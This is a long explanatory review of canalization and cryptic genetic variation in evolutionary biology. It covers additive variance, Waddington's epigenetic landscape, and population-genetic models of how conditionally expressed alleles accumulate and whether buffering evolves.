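# Canalization and cryptic genetic variation: how hidden differences build up and what novel environments reveal

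## What hidden genetic variation is and what canalization means

Members of a species usually look much alike, even though no two of them, except identical twins and clones, carry the same genes. Nearly all wild fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) have the same pattern of wing veins. Wild strains of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* all build the same egg-laying organ from three cells, even though the signalling pathway that directs those cells is twice as active in some strains as in others. Biologists call the ordinary form of a species the wild type. *Cryptic genetic variation* consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect in the conditions in which a population has lived but change the organism when conditions become unusual. One explanation for why members of a species look alike despite their genetic differences is *canalization*, meaning that evolution has made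 development resistant to disturbance.

Biologists became interested in hidden genetic variation because they were puzzled by how quickly populations often adapt when their surroundings change. A useful new mutation may take a long time to appear, and it starts as a single copy that can easily be lost by chance. By 1941, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky was writing about a concealed store of mutations, invisible when they arose, some of which might be beneficial in new circumstances.

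### Genes, traits and additive variance

A *locus* is a position in the genome, and *alleles* are the alternative versions of the DNA found there. Most animals carry two copies of each locus, so two alleles, B and b, give three *genotypes*: bb, Bb and BB. "Genotype" can also mean an individual's whole genetic make-up. The *phenotype* is anything that can be observed or measured in the organism, from wing length to the activity of a gene. Most traits depend on many loci. In *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, Paaby and Gibson (2016) estimate that well over 1,000 loci each affect human height by about a millimetre, and think that some 10,000 more each contribute a fraction of a millimetre.

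Geneticists summarise all this in one quantity, the *additive genetic variance* or V_A. Each allele has an average effect on the trait. Adding up those effects over all of an individual's alleles gives a sum, and V_A is the variance of that sum across the population. It matters because parents hand on single alleles and not their whole combinations, so only the summed average effects pass reliably to offspring. Dividing V_A by the total variance of the trait gives the heritability, h², and the response to one generation of selection is then

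R = h²S

where S is the distance between the mean of the chosen parents and the mean of the population, and R is the distance by which the offspring's mean moves. If V_A is zero, even fierce selection changes nothing. Much selection in nature is *stabilizing*: it favours an intermediate value and disfavours departures in either direction, as when very small and very large babies survive less often than those of middling weight.

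An allele's effect can depend on the alleles at other loci (*epistasis*), on the environment (*gene-by-environment interaction*), or on the other allele at the same locus (*dominance*). A recessive allele, for example, affects the trait only in individuals with two copies, so at a frequency of one percent it affects one individual in 10,000.

Cryptic genetic variation is a special case of these interactions. It has little or no effect on the phenotype in normal conditions but produces heritable differences in conditions that have been rare or absent in the population's history. Selection barely acts on an allele that affects the phenotype only once in ten thousand years, so such an allele can persist, or even become common, by chance.

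### One locus, then twenty

Suppose that bb, Bb and BB all score 10 on some trait in the usual environment, and that they score 10, 11 and 12 in a new one. Write p for the frequency of B, q for the frequency of b, and a for half the difference between the two homozygotes, bb and BB. With random mating, and with Bb exactly midway between the other two,

V_A = 2pqa².

In the usual environment, a is 0, so V_A is also 0. In the new environment, a is 1, and at p = q = 0.5 the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A direct count gives the same result: a quarter of the population scores 10, half scores 11 and a quarter scores 12, so the average squared distance from the mean of 11 is 0.5. With twenty such independent loci, V_A is 10.

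The new environment lets the population respond to selection without any change in its genes. If chance differences in upbringing add a variance of 10 in both environments, heritability rises from 0 in the usual environment to 0.5 in the new one. A breeder who picks parents 2 points above the mean then gets no response in the usual environment and a gain of 1 point in the new one. Whether the new environment also shifts the mean depends on the direction of B's effects. If B raises the trait at all twenty loci, the mean rises by 20 points. If B raises it at ten loci and lowers it at the other ten, the mean stays the same and only the spread increases.

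The amount of hidden variation depends on how common the silent alleles are as well as how many there are. At an allele frequency of p = 0.01, a locus contributes about 0.02, so it would take about twenty-five such loci to match one at which both alleles are common.

The same arithmetic applies when the genetic background changes instead of the environment, through a mutation elsewhere in the genome or a cross with a distant strain.

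Molecular geneticists usually use "cryptic variation" to mean *variants*, particular loci whose alleles have no effect until something unusual happens, while quantitative geneticists use it to mean *variance*, a rise in V_A when the population meets unusual conditions. A locus can fit one definition but not the other. Suppose the genotypes at a locus score 10, 10.5 and 11 in the usual environment and 10, 11 and 12 in a new one. V_A rises fourfold, from 0.125 to 0.5, and quantitative geneticists would call the increase cryptic variance. Under a strict reading of the molecular definition, the locus does not qualify, because its alleles already had an effect in the usual environment. The distinction matters because selection has already had some chance to sort alleles with a small visible effect.

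Whether an allele is silent also depends on the level at which one looks. According to *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* (2025), an allele with no effect on the whole organism may still alter a protein or the activity of a gene, and the allele that exposes it may itself be cryptic. For example, when two copies of a gene do the same job, losing either one may change nothing visible, but losing both causes a visible change.

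An allele's effect often depends on the environment. Paaby and Gibson cite work on nematodes that mapped loci affecting gene activity. Of the 308 loci that acted on distant genes, 59 percent had a detectable effect at only one temperature, compared with 8 percent of the 188 that acted on nearby genes. Loci with temperature-dependent effects aren't necessarily cryptic variants, because nematodes regularly experience temperature changes. Some of these loci may also have effects at both temperatures but reach statistical significance at only one. This is more likely for loci that act on distant genes, because those effects tend to be weaker.

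### Waddington's canalization

The British embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term canalization in 1942. He wanted to explain traits that look as if an animal had acquired them by use and then passed them on. Ostriches, for instance, hatch with calluses where their bodies will later press on the ground. Waddington proposed that selection could make a response to the environment such a regular part of development that it eventually appeared without the trigger. He called this *genetic assimilation* and later supported it with selection experiments on flies.

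The idea of canalization assumes that selection can make development more stable. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), Waddington proposed that natural selection tends to shape development so that it produces more or less normal organs and tissues despite slight abnormalities in the genotype or the surroundings. Ivan Schmalhausen, working independently in the Soviet Union, gave a similar account that emphasized stabilizing selection. If individuals far from the best trait value leave fewer offspring, an allele that reduces variation around that value has an advantage.

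Canalization is still usually explained with Waddington's epigenetic landscape, in which a ball rolls down a sloping surface furrowed by valleys that fork on the way down. The ball represents a piece of embryonic tissue, its descent represents development, and the ends of the valleys represent finished organs such as the eye or gut. The ball rolls back to the valley floor after a small sideways push, but a large push sends it over the ridge. A companion drawing shows the underside of the surface, held in shape by guy-ropes that run down to pegs representing genes.

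That second drawing illustrates cryptic variation fairly well. Two individuals can have the same surface even though the ropes beneath it are arranged differently. If one main rope is cut in each, the two surfaces sag in different places.

Some traits stay normal despite changes in a gene's activity. The gene *Fgf8*, for example, helps form the face in mice. When researchers lowered its activity in steps, the face stayed normal as long as activity remained above about 40 percent of the usual level.

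Turning the idea into a measurement has proved harder. Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997), in *A population genetic theory of canalization*, define canalization as the suppression of phenotypic variation, and divide it into genetic canalization, which is insensitivity to mutations, and environmental canalization, which is insensitivity to surroundings. Dworkin (2005), in *Canalization, Cryptic Variation, and Developmental Buffering*, found no agreement on a definition and described two main ones in use. Both apply to a line, meaning a set of genetically near-identical individuals, since in Dworkin's view canalization belongs to a genotype and not to a population or a species. On the first definition a line is canalized if its mean stays the same across environments, and the measure for line j is

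C_j = |μ_j,E1 − μ_j,E2|

with μ the line's mean in environments E1 and E2. In the one-locus example C is 0 for bb, 1 for Bb and 2 for BB, so bb is the most canalized of the three. The other definition ignores the means and asks whether the scatter among individuals *within* a line changes between environments. A line could keep its mean perfectly and still produce far more variable individuals under stress, in which case it passes the first test and fails the second. Dworkin's advice was to use both.

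### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

*Robustness* means that a trait changes little under a stated disturbance, whatever the reason. *Phenotypic plasticity* is the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different environments, as when the same genes can produce either a worker or a queen in social insects. Robustness, plasticity and cryptic variation correspond to different patterns of scores, and the one-locus example can show these patterns with both alleles at a frequency of 0.5.

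| Pattern | Usual environment (bb, Bb, BB) | New environment (bb, Bb, BB) | V_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to this change | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 in both |
| Plastic, with no cryptic variation | 10, 10, 10 | 12, 12, 12 | 0 in both |
| Cryptic variation | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 12 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Ordinary visible variation | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.5 in both |

Cryptic genetic variation that the environment reveals is a difference between genotypes in their plasticity that shows only in unfamiliar conditions. A population can be highly plastic and still lack this variation if all its genotypes respond to those conditions in the same way.

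The table has no row for canalization because canalization is a claim about a trait's history, which scores alone cannot show. A trait may be robust because selection made it so, because of the chemistry of its proteins, or because the genes behind it happen to form a network that absorbs most changes. *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, a paper on an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, describes a way to distinguish these causes, which is to measure robustness in populations related by descent and see whether it rose over time. *Decanalization* is a loss of robustness that leaves the trait more variable.

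Richardson and colleagues argue in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013) that the appearance of hidden variation does not prove that something had been suppressing it, although researchers have often read it that way. At the time, they knew of no gene product that anyone had shown to make a trait more robust to naturally occurring mutations than it would be without that product. The usual vocabulary encourages the inference they reject. *Buffering* is any mechanism that keeps a genetic or environmental difference from changing the trait, and *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility* (2026) applies the term "buffer genes" to genes whose reduced activity reveals cryptic variation. Others call them *capacitors*, after the device that stores electric charge. The best-known candidate is the gene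 for the protein Hsp90.

Breaking a gene can reveal hidden variation even if the gene never buffered the trait against mutations. In an invented example, 20 of 100 new mutations affect a trait only while gene G works, 20 affect it only when G is broken, and 60 never affect it. G gives the trait no overall protection, since the same number of mutations affect it whether or not G works. Over many generations in a population with a working G, stabilizing selection removes the first 20 mutations but cannot act on the second 20. An experimenter who then breaks G sees the effects of those 20 and concludes that G had been buffering them. But the remaining mutations are a biased sample, because selection had already removed the ones that affected the trait while G worked.

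### Novel conditions and stressful ones

Most experiments that expose hidden variation use harsh treatments, especially heat, but by definition cryptic variation should appear in novel conditions whether or not they are harsh. A *novel* environment is one that the population has rarely or never met. A *stressful* environment is one that lowers fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) compared with the best environment in which the population actually lives. Frost is stressful for an alpine plant but hardly novel. Selection has acted over thousands of winters against alleles that are harmful in the cold, so routine stress of this kind should expose little cryptic variation. Animals that reach an island with plentiful new food and no predators are in an environment that is novel but not stressful.

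Studies do not always distinguish novel environments from stressful ones, and the two often coincide. *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* (2026), for example, treats "novel or stressful environments" as a single class. *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* (2026) reports that genetic variance in fitness rose in two species of *Senecio*, plants of the daisy family, in novel environments where plasticity could no longer maintain fitness. Because those environments were both new to the plants and bad for them, the rise alone cannot show whether novelty or stress was responsible. The paper suggests that the cause may be conditionally neutral alleles, which are harmless in the home environment but affect fitness elsewhere, though further experiments would have to confirm this.

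Biologists are still uncertain how much of this variation natural populations hold, and whether evolved buffering hides it or it simply builds up because selection doesn't act on it. They are also unsure which events expose it outside the laboratory, and how often. The most important question is whether the traits that appear are harmful, useful or random with respect to the new conditions. A V_A of 10 does not show whether high scorers or low scorers will do better, or whether all of them will do badly. If buffering has sheltered damaging mutations, exposure should mostly hurt. If rare exposures have already removed the worst alleles, those that remain should be better than a random draw. If selection has never acted on the alleles, exposure may simply widen the spread on both sides of the old mean, leaving some individuals better suited to the new conditions and others worse.

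## Theory: why selection barely reaches genes that matter only in rare conditions

Whether hidden alleles are harmful or useful depends largely on how much selection has already acted on them. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of this for any alleles that matter in some conditions but not others, even if no buffering has evolved.

### Averaging the cost

A mutation may lower fitness only in some condition X, such as a severe heat wave. In X, individuals with two copies leave a fraction s fewer offspring than individuals with none, and individuals with one copy leave a fraction hs fewer. While the allele is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy, so the typical carrier's fitness in X is reduced by hs. If only a fraction f of individuals meets X, the average reduction in fitness across all carriers is f·hs.

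Mutation keeps adding new copies while selection removes old ones. Write u for the mutation rate per gene copy per generation and p for the allele's frequency. Mutation then adds about u to the frequency each generation and selection takes away about f·hs·p, which are the approximations for a rare allele that the Evolution textbook's *Chapter 17 Answers* derive for an ordinary selection coefficient. The two balance when

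p ≈ u/(f·hs).

This holds only while p is small, and it ignores *genetic drift*, the random change in allele frequencies that occurs because each generation has a finite number of parents. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. N_e is usually well below the number of individuals alive. Drift outweighs selection roughly when f·hs falls below 1/(2N_e).

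In the table, u is 10⁻⁵, hs is 0.01 and N_e is 10,000, so 1/(2N_e) is 0.00005. The last column shows how often the allele goes to fixation (replaces all the alternatives) relative to an allele that has no effect on fitness. The standard formula for this ratio is x/(eˣ − 1), with x = 4N_e·f·hs, if two copies of the allele reduce fitness twice as much as one.

| Fraction exposed, f | Average cost, f·hs | Cost as a multiple of 1/(2N_e) | Expected frequency | Fixation rate relative to a neutral allele |
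|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.2 | effectively neutral | 0.81 |

The frequency of 0.1 at f = 0.01 is an average over many such loci. Drift is already strong at this value of f, so the allele would be absent or very rare at most loci and common at a few. At f = 0.001 the formula gives a frequency of 1, but it no longer applies at that value.

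An allele at a frequency of 0.1 contributes about 90 times as much variance in a new environment as one with the same effect at 0.001, according to the formula for V_A. Once an allele is effectively neutral, the harm it would do in X barely affects whether it spreads or is lost. The number of such alleles in the population then depends on the effective population size, the mutation rate and the proportion of mutations whose effects are conditional.

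A similar rule applies to recessive alleles. A copy does harm only when paired with another copy, which happens with probability p under random mating, so p replaces f. The balance becomes u = sp², or p = √(u/s). If u = 10⁻⁵ and two copies reduce fitness by 0.01, p is about 0.03, roughly thirty times the frequency of an allele that reduces fitness by the same amount in a single copy.

### A few individuals each generation, or everyone at once

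An exposure of one percent can mean that one individual in a hundred meets X every generation, or that the whole population meets X once every hundred generations. The two patterns have almost the same effect on an allele that is only slightly harmful in X. If hs is 0.01, 99 percent of the copies remain after a hundred generations of scattered exposure (0.9999¹⁰⁰) or after a single generation in which every carrier is exposed. If the allele kills its carriers in X, about 37 percent of the copies remain after a hundred generations of scattered exposure (0.99¹⁰⁰), but none remain after one shared exposure.

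Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, extended earlier theory to show that the two patterns relax selection by about the same amount, even when different parts of a species' range exchange few migrants. This is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when the intervals between exposures are long. Between shared exposures the allele drifts with no selection against it, and a neutral allele that becomes fixed takes about 4N_e generations on average to do so, or 40,000 in the example. The average loss of fitness is a reasonable guide only if X returns much sooner than that.

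Shared exposure can also wipe out the population if an allele that is lethal in the rare condition has become fixed. Scattered exposure can kill at most the one percent of individuals who encounter the condition in each generation. But shared exposure reveals heritable differences across the whole population at the same time, so the population can respond to selection immediately.

A population can also lose a useful response that it seldom needs. In a 2007 model, whose abstract appears on the BIO5 Institute's *Joanna Masel* page, the term 1/(m + s/2) dominates the expected time to loss, where m is the rate of mutations that disable the response and s is the advantage of doing without it. If m is 10⁻⁵ and s is zero, the term is 100,000 generations. Population size makes little difference because the time grows only with its logarithm.

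### Models of genes that only some individuals use

Ecologists worked out much of this while studying why species specialise. In 1994 Tadeusz Kawecki showed that mutations harmful only in a rarely used habitat tend to accumulate, which is a disadvantage of being a generalist. Michael Whitlock argued in 1996 that species with narrow niches should adapt faster, because selection acts on their useful alleles in nearly every individual.

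Van Dyken and Wade applied this reasoning to gene sequences. In their model, every individual carries and transmits a gene, but only a fraction φ expresses it (φ corresponds to f above). Restricted expression lets harmful mutations accumulate, both as variation within species and as differences between them, and makes it harder for beneficial mutations to spread. A new mutation with a one percent advantage has roughly a 2 percent chance of becoming established if every carrier benefits, but only a 0.02 percent chance if one carrier in a hundred does. As φ falls, more sites in the gene become effectively neutral, and eventually the gene may stop working. The excess of sequence variation should be greatest in species with a large N_e. In a population with an N_e of 50, an allele with an hs of 0.01 is already at the edge of neutrality when everyone expresses it, so restricting its expression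 changes little.

This weakening of selection limits how many separate responses an organism can maintain. Snell-Rood, Van Dyken and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution*, argue that a wider range of plasticity leads to a greater accumulation of mutations. Genes used in only one environment can specialise in it because changes in them do no damage elsewhere, but this also means that selection in other environments does not remove their harmful mutations. An organism with ten equally common environments and a separate set of genes for each would use each set only a tenth of the time.

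Few genes matter only in rare conditions. Many are *pleiotropic*, meaning that they influence several traits or work in several contexts, and even a tiny effect in ordinary conditions can restore selection. If the allele also reduces fitness by c when X is absent, the average reduction becomes f·hs + (1 − f)c. With f = 0.001 and hs = 0.01, a c of just 0.0001 raises the average from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, which is back above the drift threshold. Most laboratory experiments could not detect a fitness difference that small, so selection may still act on an allele that appears to have no effect in the laboratory.

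Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, a preprint, put this into a model of traits under stabilizing selection. They use r for the share of a trait's activity that belongs to the rare condition, so r is 1 for a trait used only there and 0.5 for one used equally in both conditions. While the rare condition is absent, the variance V of the underlying trait value around its optimum changes each generation according to

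V_next = V/(1 + 2SV) + σ_m², with S = σ_s(1 − r)²

where σ_s is the strength of stabilizing selection and σ_m the typical size of a mutation's effect. The average fitness due to this one trait when the condition returns is (1 + 2σ_s r²V)^(−1/2). The values that Wang and DuBose used in their simulations were σ_s = 1 and σ_m = 0.1. After fifty generations without the condition, these give a fitness of 0.71 for a trait with r = 1 and 0.97 for one with r = 0.5. The decay is fast because the model assumes a high mutation rate, so the comparison between the two traits means more than the number of generations. Like Van Dyken and Wade, they found similar results whether a few individuals met the condition in every generation or everyone met it at long intervals. When r itself could evolve, the ordinary and rare uses of a trait tended to separate and the unused response decayed faster.

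Pleiotropy can also make a cryptic allele common. Duveau and Félix (2012, *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*) traced part of the hidden variation in the development of the egg-laying organ of the worm *C. elegans* to a change in the gene *nath-10*. The same change alters sperm number and the rate of egg laying, and gives a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection for those effects may well have spread the allele, and its hidden effect with it. Migration can also make a cryptic allele common. Paaby and Gibson point out that field studies of local adaptation often find alleles that affect a trait in one environment but not in another, so an allele that is neutral where it now occurs may have become common somewhere it was useful.

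### Evidence from gene sequences

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a good test of whether rare use weakens selection. It lives as single cells while food lasts. When the cells starve, they gather into a slug and then form a fruiting body, in which some die to build a stalk and others become spores. Many generations of solitary growth pass between social episodes. In *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019) compared 67 wild strains and identified 1,650 genes with more than 90 percent of their activity in the social stage.

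These social genes varied more between strains than other genes. Seventy-nine of them had, in at least one strain, a mutation that adds an early stop signal and cuts the protein short. Random sets of the same size had 46 to 72 such genes. The social genes had also diverged faster than other genes from their counterparts in a distantly related strain from Mexico.

De Oliveira and colleagues found neither of the patterns expected from conflict between strains in the same slug, which biologists had proposed as another explanation for the faster evolution of social genes. An arms race in which one winning allele after another sweeps through the species should reduce variation, and selection that maintains rival strategies should hold alleles at intermediate frequencies. The extra variation persisted among social genes with conserved sequences and expression, so it did not come only from genes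 that the amoeba could do without. Genes inactive at every stage sampled, which presumably respond to some other condition, showed the same excess.

A higher mutation rate would also increase variation, but by itself it should not raise the rate of protein-changing substitutions relative to silent ones. That ratio was higher in the social genes, though still below 1, as expected when selection mostly removes changes. Among social genes with conserved expression, it was not significantly higher. Low gene activity is another possible explanation, because *Evidence for Widespread Positive and Negative Selection*, on the plant *Capsella grandiflora*, reports weaker selection against harmful changes in less active genes. But the amoeba's social genes are fairly active when switched on, and their excess variation remained after de Oliveira and colleagues excluded the least active ones.

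Results from other species are consistent with this but less decisive. In horned beetles, whose males develop into different forms depending on nutrition, genes that are more active in one form have diverged more than genes that both forms share, according to *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles*. *Alternative splicing in seasonal plasticity and the potential for adaptation* examines a species with distinct seasonal forms and lists relaxed selection as one possible influence on sequence variation, along with mechanisms that stabilise the forms against genetic differences.

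The sequence evidence supports the link between infrequent use and weak selection, but all these conditions recur. Amoebae starve regularly, and beetle larvae often differ in how well they feed. Most of the variation studied is therefore not cryptic in the strict sense, and sequences alone do not show what effects it would have in an unfamiliar environment.

### Masel's case for a better-than-random pool

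Variation under weak selection may contain more than defects. In *Cryptic Genetic Variation Is Enriched for Potential Adaptations*, Masel (2006) modelled variation that is partly shielded from selection, assuming that alleles harmful in all environments do more damage than alleles that could be useful in a future one. Slight exposure to selection then removes many of the most harmful alleles and leaves a higher proportion of potentially useful ones.

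Masel (2013), in *Evolutionary capacitance*, explains the idea using a two-peaked distribution of mutational effects, in which most mutations either destroy a function or tinker with it. Adaptation comes from the tinkering mutations. Selection is effective only on alleles whose effects on fitness exceed a fairly sharp threshold, which Masel puts on the order of 1/N_e. Partial shielding from selection can leave the destructive alleles above this threshold and the tinkering alleles below it.

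Suppose f is 0.001, meaning either that one carrier in a thousand shows the allele's effect or that every carrier shows a thousandth of it. With the earlier numbers, the drift threshold is 0.00005. A severely harmful allele with an hs of 0.5 reduces fitness by an average of 0.0005, ten times that threshold, and mutation maintains it at a frequency of about 0.02. A mildly harmful allele with an hs of 0.01 reduces fitness by an average of 0.00001 and drifts almost freely. The dividing line is an hs of 1/(2N_e·f), which is 0.05 here.

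The advantage is larger if adaptation requires several changes at once. Suppose that half of new mutations are destructive but only 5 percent of the alleles in the filtered pool are. Filtering then raises the chance that one randomly chosen allele is harmless from 50 to 95 percent, a factor of about two. It raises the chance that five randomly chosen alleles are all harmless from 3 to 77 percent, a factor of about 25. Griswold and Masel (2009) call this filtering "pre-selection" in *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI +]*, a study of a yeast prion. They note that without it, releasing many variants together would probably do more harm than good, because a few badly damaging alleles would outweigh any mildly useful ones.

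Masel's conclusion depends on the two-peaked distribution, and it also requires that the small effects selection acted on in the past predict the large effects that appear later. That is plausible for an allele that ruins a protein, since the loss is likely to be harmful in most environments, but much less so for an allele that is harmful only in a condition the population has never experienced. Past exposure to milder or similar conditions could let selection remove some of these alleles, but slight expression in the usual environment could not.

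The textbook approximation above treats exposure as constant, but exposure may also come in bursts. In *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Nelson and Masel start from the expectation that unexpressed sequences are mostly harmful, because selection cannot act on them. They found that, even without a capacitor, error rates rose temporarily as populations adapted to a changing environment, which exposed these sequences to selection and made the readily accessible mutations more benign.

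### When exposure is too rare

Selection stops removing alleles that are harmful in X if exposure becomes rare enough. Even an allele that kills every carrier in X reduces average fitness by only f, so drift determines whether it spreads once f falls below 1/(2N_e). With an N_e of 10,000, that threshold is one shared exposure in 20,000 generations, which is also the average time since two randomly chosen copies of a neutral gene last had a common ancestor. Over such periods, alleles that are lethal in X can become fixed, and the hidden variation is then useless for adapting to X because no individual survives there.

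X can threaten a population much sooner if many loci are vulnerable. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent loci mutates at a rate of 10⁻⁵ to an allele that is lethal in X even in a single copy. If a population starts without these alleles, each reaches a frequency of about 0.001 after 100 generations without X. Individuals then carry an average of two such alleles, and only the 14 percent or so who carry none survive when X arrives. After 500 generations the average is ten, and only about one individual in 22,000 survives. If one individual in a hundred encountered X every generation instead, the average would settle at two. X would then kill 86 percent of the exposed individuals, but less than one percent of the population, each generation.

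Enrichment therefore needs an intermediate amount of exposure. If there is too much, selection removes the mildly harmful alleles as well, and if there is too little, it leaves the lethal ones. The limits depend on N_e, the number of loci involved and how the exposures are spread over time, and biologists rarely know all of these for a natural population.

### Telling the possible outcomes apart

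The distribution of fitness on release should differ depending on whether the pool of cryptic variation is mostly harmful, enriched or random. A mostly harmful pool should lower mean fitness and add a long tail of very unfit individuals. Enrichment should largely remove that tail, while random effects should leave the mean unchanged.

Variation that is symmetric in a trait is not necessarily symmetric in its effects on fitness. In the twenty-locus example, effects go in both directions and V_A is 10 in the new environment. If the best trait value stays at the old mean, every departure from it is a disadvantage. If the best value moves up by 3 points, about one individual in five has genes that place it at least that far above the mean. Because the same released variation can help or harm depending on where the best value lies, an experimenter has to measure survival and reproduction as well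 as the trait.

Average fitness can fall without revealing any genetic differences, as when a heat wave halves everyone's number of offspring. Researchers therefore need to measure how fitness varies among many genotypes, with several individuals of each, in both the old and new environments. To test Masel's argument, they could compare these natural variants with a second set of lines in which new mutations have built up under as little selection as possible. If a smaller share of the natural variants than of the new mutations causes severe defects in the new environment, past selection has probably removed some of the most harmful variants. Similar shares would suggest that it has not.

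Allele frequencies can also be used to test whether selection has acted. If occasional exposure has removed the worst alleles, alleles that are more harmful in the new condition should be rarer, whereas harm and frequency should be unrelated if selection has never acted. Neither test can detect a harmful allele that has become fixed, because every individual carries it and it adds nothing to the variance. Crosses with a population that lacks the allele could reveal it.

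## Theory: whether buffering evolves or comes with any complex gene network

Alleles that have effects only in rare conditions can build up without buffering, but buffering would add to this hidden variation by masking alleles that would otherwise have visible effects. Biologists disagree about where buffering comes from. Waddington and Schmalhausen thought that stabilizing selection produced it. Others think that any gene network complex enough to build an organism already resists most disturbances, and that its robustness needs no special explanation.

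### What selection could gain from buffering

Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best trait value, and that the population's mean sits at that value. Average fitness is then

w̄ = w_max − k(V_G + V_E)

where w_max is the fitness of an individual at the best value, k is the strength of stabilizing selection, V_G is the genetic variance and V_E is the variance due to the environment, including random accidents of development. An allele that reduces either variance without moving the mean raises average fitness. This is Waddington's argument in algebraic form, and Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, treat it as the standard model of how robustness evolves.

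Resisting mutations raises fitness only slightly. When mutation and selection balance, a harmful allele settles at a frequency of about u/(hs), where u is the mutation rate per locus and hs is the fitness loss from one copy. Each individual has two copies of the locus, so it carries 2u/(hs) harmful alleles on average. The expected loss is therefore 2u, whatever the value of hs, because more damaging alleles are proportionally rarer. If a trait depends on 100 loci and u is 10⁻⁵, the total loss is 0.002, so even a perfect buffer with no side effects could raise fitness by only 0.2 percent.

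In the 1997 model by Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian, stronger stabilizing selection kept increasing resistance to environmental disturbance, but it increased resistance to mutations only up to a point. Beyond that point, selection removed so much genetic variation that little was left to buffer.

De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, conclude that the advantage of a buffering allele is of the order of U, the total rate of the mutations it buffers, minus any reduction in fitness the allele itself causes. Selection can favour the allele only if the population is larger than about 1/U, which is 500 individuals for the 100-locus trait but 50,000 for a buffer that protects a single gene. The advantage could be much larger for a buffering allele whose protein helps hundreds of others to fold, since U then covers mutations in all their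 genes.

Whether buffering evolves also depends on how a species reproduces. A buffer raises the fitness of mutants but doesn't help individuals already at the best trait value. In a sexual population, the buffering allele keeps moving between genetic backgrounds and has an advantage whenever it ends up in a mutant. In a large asexual population, it stays in the lineage where it arose, so unmutated individuals with the buffer have an advantage over those without it only if some of their mutant descendants mutate back.

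Selection for mutational robustness faces further obstacles. A buffer that also dampens the effects of useful mutations is a handicap while a population is still adapting. De Visser and colleagues also describe theoretical studies in which loci with high mutation rates became more robust while the others became less so, often making the trait as a whole less robust.

### Resistance to the environment may come first

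Environmental disturbances affect every individual in every generation, so resisting them raises fitness more than resisting mutations does. Suppose V_E is 10 and k is 0.005. Environmental variance then reduces average fitness by 0.05, and an allele that removes a tenth of that variance raises fitness by 0.005, more than twice the gain from the perfect mutational buffer above. According to de Visser and colleagues, new mutations generally add only about a thousandth to a hundredth of V_E to a trait's variance in one generation.

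This kind of robustness seems to evolve in the wild. Hermisson and Wagner cite Australian blowflies in which a mutation for insecticide resistance at first made the left and right sides less alike, until selection favoured alleles at other loci that reduced this asymmetry. In theory, selection should have reduced V_E much further, and Hermisson and Wagner see the main puzzle as why it is still so large for most traits.

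Resistance to mutations could evolve as a by-product of resistance to environmental change, if the same mechanisms protect against both. A protein that folds reliably in the heat may also fold reliably with a slightly altered sequence. Computer models of RNA folding support this idea, because simulated molecules that keep their shape when the temperature changes also keep it when they mutate.

Environmental and genetic robustness are more loosely linked in gene networks. Le Rouzic (2022), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, simulated networks and measured five kinds of robustness, including resistance to noise at the start of development, noise at the end, and inherited mutations. The five were substantially correlated, but direct selection could change them separately. Le Rouzic also cites a 2018 simulation in which networks became more sensitive to the environment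 while becoming less sensitive to mutations. Selection for environmental robustness may therefore often produce genetic robustness, but a biologist cannot infer one from the other.

### The dispute over dominance

Geneticists had a similar argument about dominance before Waddington introduced the term canalization. A normal allele is usually dominant over a broken one, meaning that one working copy is enough for a normal phenotype. In 1928 Ronald Fisher proposed that selection had produced this dominance by favouring alleles at other loci that made carriers of one broken copy look normal. The main objection was that low mutation rates keep carriers of a broken copy of any particular gene so rare that Fisher's proposed alleles would gain an advantage of only about 10⁻⁵.

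Sewall Wright attributed dominance to the chemistry of enzymes. An enzyme is usually one of several in a pathway, and each further increase in its activity speeds up the pathway by less. Suppose a pathway's output is E/(E + 0.1), where E is the activity of one enzyme relative to its normal level. Output is 0.91 at normal activity and 0.83 at half of it, so losing one of the two gene copies lowers output by only 8 percent. If normal activity were a tenth as high, the same loss would lower output by a third. Selection for high output moves a population onto the flat part of the curve, where most mutations have little effect, without favouring robustness itself.

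J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1930 that organisms make more enzyme than they usually need as a safety margin against unusual conditions, and that this margin also covers the loss of one copy of the gene. De Visser and colleagues match the three positions to three general theories of robustness. In Fisher's theory, selection directly favours resistance to mutations. In Haldane's, that resistance is a by-product of selection for environmental robustness, and in Wright's it results from how the trait works.

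Wright's explanation gained ground in 1981, when Henrik Kacser and James Burns argued that dominance is an unavoidable property of pathways with many enzymes. Most biologists now reject Fisher's explanation, although some have disputed that dominance is unavoidable, and Wright himself thought that evolution could modify it. The case against Fisher depends on the low mutation rate of a single gene, so it does not rule out selection for a mechanism that protects hundreds of genes.

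### A network selected only for stability

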